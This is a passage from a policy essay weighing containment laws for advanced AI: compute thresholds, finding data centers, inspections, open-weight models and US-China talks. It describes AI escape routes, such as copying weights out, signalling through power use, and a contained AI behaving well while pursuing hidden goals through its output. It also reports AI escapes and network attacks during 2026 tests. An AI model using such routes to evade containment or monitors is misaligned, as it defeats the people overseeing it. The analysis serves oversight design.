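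**A model whose weights are already public** can't be put back in a facility, because thousands of people may have copies, including people in countries where the rule doesn't apply. The EU Code of Practice partly accounts for this by dropping its security measures for a model once the developer has published the weights.

The regulator could still try to control the computers that run it. ControlAI proposes licensing data centers that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second and requiring them to check who their customers are. That threshold is roughly the capacity of 100 Nvidia H100 processors, which were standard in 2024. A determined user could run many public models on eight of them, well below the limit. The rule would have more effect on anyone who tried to make the model much more capable, because extensive retraining needs a larger site.

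The specimen rule is therefore useful only before publication. The third clause counts weights as output, and reviewers cannot read them, so the fifth clause would require the developer to prove that the model was safe without containment. A court might uphold this requirement if Mark and Scher are right that the First Amendment doesn't protect weights. The requirement would in effect ban most open-weight developers with a covered model from publishing it until someone found a way to produce that proof.

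## Would a containment rule make advanced AI safer?

A containment rule could prevent a catastrophe only if several conditions all held. The table gives each condition an invented probability, assuming the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Probability | Chance that everything so far holds |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers the dangerous systems | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Their developers comply | 0.8 | 0.64 |
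| The room or building holds | 0.9 | 0.58 |
| Sealing the AI in removes its motive for harm or blocks the means | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| The work doesn't move to uncontained systems | 0.6 | 0.17 |

Someone with these views thinks each condition is at least as likely as not to hold, but should put the chance that they all hold at only about 17 percent. Perfect walls would raise that chance to just 19 percent. A reliable way to build myopic agents would help more. If it raised the probability of that condition from 0.5 to 0.9, the overall chance would be 31 percent.

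The probabilities have to be conditional because the conditions affect each other. If someone estimated the five separately, the true chance that all of them hold could be anywhere from zero to 50 percent, depending on how much the failures overlap. A competent regulator would define the dangerous systems well and catch more violations, so coverage and compliance would tend to succeed or fail together. But making the rule stricter by lowering its threshold would improve coverage and weaken compliance, because more companies would have a reason to cheat or leave. The room is also more likely to contain an AI that isn't trying to escape.

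The 17 percent is the chance of complete success, and a rule that partly fails could still do good. If four developers out of five comply, accidents at those four become less likely. But a rule can also do harm by sending work to less careful developers. Suppose complete success would lower the probability of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point, for an expected reduction of 0.17 points, and there is a 40 percent chance that the work moves, whatever happens to the other conditions. The rule would then increase the overall risk if the move raised the probability of a catastrophe by more than 0.43 points.

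### What an imperfect rule could achieve

Accidents are easier to prevent than catastrophes. An agent needs a network connection to break into another company's servers during a test, and an air gap removes that connection whether or not the agent is myopic. Most of the incidents of 2026 were of this kind.

Imperfect isolation can also give people time to respond. Suppose an AI tries to copy its one-terabyte weights to an outside computer. The copy would take about 13 minutes over an ordinary data center connection of 10 gigabits per second, but 93 days through a leak of 1 megabit per second, which would give staff a good chance of noticing. The slower connection would not help against a short message to an accomplice, which would take a fraction of a second either way.

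A law would also bind rivals equally, so a company that contained its models would lose less business to competitors.

Governments have already shown that they can act quickly against a particular model. AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box* describes how the US Commerce Department suspended global access to two Anthropic models under export control law in June 2026. Access stopped on June 12 and returned on July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The suspension was possible because the models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act call export law an awkward tool for this. Under a containment law, developers would at least know in advance what they had to do.

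### Companies just below the threshold

A company can avoid a rule that applies above 10²⁶ training operations by stopping slightly below that number. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules based on a model's characteristics may quickly become outdated. They also point out that an AI system's abilities depend increasingly on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. A company could therefore train a slightly smaller model and make up the difference by letting it work longer on each problem.

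Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. Anthropic's proposed framework partly does this. According to Baker Botts, it would cover developers of very large models if AI brings them over $500 million a year or if their annual spending on AI research is above $1 billion. A company of that size could not exempt one project by making its model a little smaller, as long as it trained very large models in other projects. But the framework would miss a small company that found a cheap way to build dangerous AI.

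Any compute threshold also has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Under the 2025 Senate bill on testing advanced AI, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the covered systems, but Biometric Update reports that the definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This would stop an agency from expanding its own powers, but it could also leave the threshold too high for years while Congress dealt with other business.

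### Finding the sites

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how governments could enforce limits on AI hardware. It divides the problem into controlling what happens at monitored sites, ensuring that new chips go to those sites, and finding undeclared sites.

They consider monitored sites manageable because, in the worst case, someone can cut the power. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print them, and three companies make the fast memory these processors need. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes using these suppliers to enforce hard limits on the computing power that companies use to train and run AI.

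Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Epoch AI has located the buildings that house just 15 percent of the total, but it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

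Satellites can reliably spot data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for around 10,000 Nvidia H100 processors or their equivalent. These data centers stand out because they need large cooling plants, which few other buildings of their size do. Smaller ones look more like other buildings. The next table shows how many processors it would take to reach each training threshold in about 290 days, if each one can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice.

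| Training threshold | Processors needed | How visible the site is |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 10,000 | Mostly detectable by satellite |
| 10²⁵ operations | 1,000 | Hard to tell from other buildings |
| 10²⁴ operations | 100 | Fits in a 12-meter container |

A threshold of 10²⁶ is therefore close to the lowest that satellites can help enforce today. If better training methods made models dangerous at a tenth of that compute, inspectors would have to find much smaller sites among many more buildings.

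These estimates assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 processors, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a developer could in principle train a model under the sea on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, but that this would be much harder than the alternatives. A site in a mine with its own power supply would be easier to maintain, and the builders could disguise the construction as ordinary mining.

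Secret sites are a bigger problem for a treaty than for a national law. A large American company would have to hide a site from its auditors, suppliers and employees, any of whom might report it. A government that wanted to cheat could conceal its engineers' work better and punish anyone who talked.

### Checking what happens inside

Once inspectors know where a site is, they need to find out what its computers are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent ways:

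- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The methods that rely on people could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined government could probably get around the chip features and monitoring devices. They find plausible solutions to every problem they identify, but many of the devices don't exist yet.

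Their methods are meant to establish what a data center computes, but a containment inspector also has to know what leaves the building. The two aims can conflict. If a power meter sends its readings to an inspector outside, an AI could send a message by varying the power it uses. The inspector could keep the readings inside until the session ended, but would then learn of a violation hours or weeks late.

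An air gap also makes some inspections easier, because nobody can use the computers remotely and everything that enters or leaves has to go through a door where an inspector can check it. Shutting down all the chips is easier when they are in one place.

Inspectors from a rival country would be harder to accommodate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities, because foreign inspectors might see secrets there. That is hard to reconcile with protecting the most valuable models at secure government sites, so a country might have to choose between guarding its models from spies and letting a rival check that it is following the rules.

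Even perfect inspection would not show that the rule worked because, as Baker and colleagues note, confirming compliance with a technical rule doesn't show that the rule achieves its purpose. An inspector could find every cable disconnected and every wall intact and still learn nothing about the AI's motives.

### When the walls hold but the AI is dangerous

An AI whose goals extend beyond its time in the sealed room can behave well there and advance those goals through what people later do with its output. The room would pass every inspection because inspectors would be checking the containment, not the AI's plan.

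A containment room could leave a developer less safe than having no room if the developer trusted it too much. Suppose the developer's other safeguards, such as monitoring and reviewing the AI's work, stop 90 percent of dangerous attempts, so 10 percent succeed. Adding a room that stopped half of the rest would reduce that to 5 percent. But if the developer relied on the room and let the other safeguards weaken until they stopped only 50 percent, 25 percent of attempts would succeed.

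The law could reduce this danger by treating physical containment as an addition to other safeguards. It could also require the developer to state whether its case for safety depends on myopia and, if so, to provide the evidence that the AI is myopic. Inspectors would then have a reason to examine the AI as well as the building, though this may become increasingly difficult. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026) that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, partly because their behavior is harder to understand.

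Critics can also object that a contained model is of little use until it or its output leaves containment, so containment only postpones the danger. This is largely true of a model the developer intends to sell, because isolation during training makes the released model safer only if the developer discovers its real aims before release.

The objection is weaker for some kinds of research. If a contained AI wrote a proof that simple software could check, people could use the proof without trusting the AI or releasing it. Much of the benefit of containment would come from work like this, where reviewers can confirm that an answer is right without knowing why the AI gave it.

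### Relocation and open-weight models

A developer that disliked the rule could carry its model's weights abroad on a drive, but moving a site that uses hundreds of megawatts would be much harder. The developer would also need to buy advanced chips, and governments already restrict where these can go. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the United States will restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. A country could also bar companies from selling covered models within its borders if they trained them without containment.

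These barriers can be evaded, though. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, helped supply restricted chips to China. Progress will also continue through better data and algorithms if an agreement limits only computing power, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). The paper also considers restricting research on training a model across many scattered computers, because that research could undermine inspections.

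Biotechnology companies stayed in Cambridge, but that is only limited evidence that AI companies would stay under a containment rule, because a company that sells AI agents would lose most of its product if it had to keep the agents contained.

Open-weight models are a more immediate problem because they can undermine containment without any company having to move. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these models were about four months behind the frontier. If that gap holds, freely available models will gain a dangerous ability about four months after a contained model does, unless the rule also binds developers who publish their models' weights.

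Supporters of the rule can reply that a four-month head start is worth having. If a contained model finds serious flaws in widely used software, its developer can report them to the software's maintainers before an open model lets anyone exploit them. This works if the maintainers can fix the flaws and users install the fixes in time. Four months wouldn't be enough for a hospital that takes a year to replace its equipment. The head start is also useless if the danger comes from training itself, because the open-weight developer will run the same risk four months later without any containment.

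Containment might widen the gap if open-weight developers rely partly on copying leading models' answers, since they would lose access to them. It might also narrow the gap by slowing the leaders. The net effect would depend on how much open-weight developers learn from the leaders and how much they discover themselves.

### Where governments stand

No major government has adopted a containment rule. The strongest binding law, the European Union's AI Act, requires cybersecurity and incident reporting, and the accompanying Code of Practice calls only for measures such as sandboxes.

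President Trump has encouraged companies to police themselves. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in November 2026, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and several Republicans also support rules for frontier models. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain.

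Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is 290 and 67 if everyone votes. A containment law that Trump vetoed would therefore need dozens of Republican votes. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress. A single state's rule would be easier to avoid than a national one, because a company could build its next data center in another state.

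China's position is mixed. Rediff reports that, according to the state news agency Xinhua, President Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". But Xi also promotes open-source AI as a way for developing countries to catch up, and nobody can contain a model once its developer has published it.

In September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the November summit, Bessent said he expected the two governments to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the summit, the two presidents agreed that people should always be involved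 in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

None of this commits either country to isolating its models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic law requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The countries would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other.

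Researchers have drafted much stronger terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would limit the compute used in training, restrict some research, and allow sanctions and visa bans against countries that refused to cooperate. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require AI chips to be in monitored facilities. Satellites alone could not enforce that limit, since 100 processors could reach it within a year, so the agreement would have to rely on keeping track of chips and on intelligence work.

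As a first step toward a containment agreement, each country could declare its largest training sites and let the other's inspectors confirm that they had no outside network connection. This would reveal less than an inspection of the models themselves, but it would be weaker evidence of compliance, because a country could isolate the declared sites while training another model elsewhere.

### Three versions of the rule

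| Containment for | What it could prevent | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous tests only | Attacks on outside systems during tests | Escapes during training, harm from internal agents, and anything after release |
| Training and internal deployment above a threshold | Most direct network attacks before release | Influence through approved output, smaller models, and anything after release |
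| All use of covered models | Direct action by the AI on outside systems, if users comply | Influence through approved output, illegal copies, and models abroad |

**A rule covering only dangerous tests** would require a developer to use an air-gapped facility whenever it reduced a model's safeguards to see, for example, how well the model could hack. The rule would probably have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face and the Anthropic breaches, which all happened during cybersecurity tests. It wouldn't have prevented OpenAI's September escape, which happened during training.

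Fewer things have to go right for this version to work. The AI's motives matter less because the barrier only has to block network attacks during the test, and the cost is too low to drive many companies away. If coverage, compliance and the barrier each have a 90 percent chance of being adequate, the chance that all three are is 73 percent. But that is only the chance of preventing one kind of accident, and a model could be working on the company's connected network days after the test ends.

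**All training and internal deployment above a threshold.** The specimen rule is of this type, and the 17 percent estimate fits this version best. This version would have covered the September escape and would also cover the agents that write a company's code. Containing training would be much less burdensome than containing internal deployment. OpenAI now does its frontier training without live internet access, so isolating training is evidently practical, although a full air gap would be harder. Containing every internal agent would mean stopping the agents between sessions and reviewing their code before anyone used it in a product.

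A legislature could therefore require isolation for training and dangerous tests immediately and phase in the rule for internal deployment. In the meantime, it would have to accept that a company could move a model out of isolation before anyone knew the model's aims. If the company did so without good evidence about the model, its employees would be the first people outside the isolated facility to depend on the model's work.

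Applying the rule to **all use** would stop companies from selling covered models as connected chatbots and agents. This would cover more of the danger, but it would also give people much stronger reasons to break the rule or move abroad. If coverage rises to 0.95, but compliance falls to 0.5 and the chance that the work does not move abroad falls to 0.2, the chance of complete success is only 4 percent, with the other values unchanged.

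It would also be the hardest to enforce. Many public models can run on eight processors, which use less than a thousandth of the power of the smallest site that satellites reliably detect. A government could still require containment for all use of a few models it considered too dangerous to release, provided their developers had never let copies leave a licensed facility. Researchers could then bring their questions to the model and take away only what reviewers approved.
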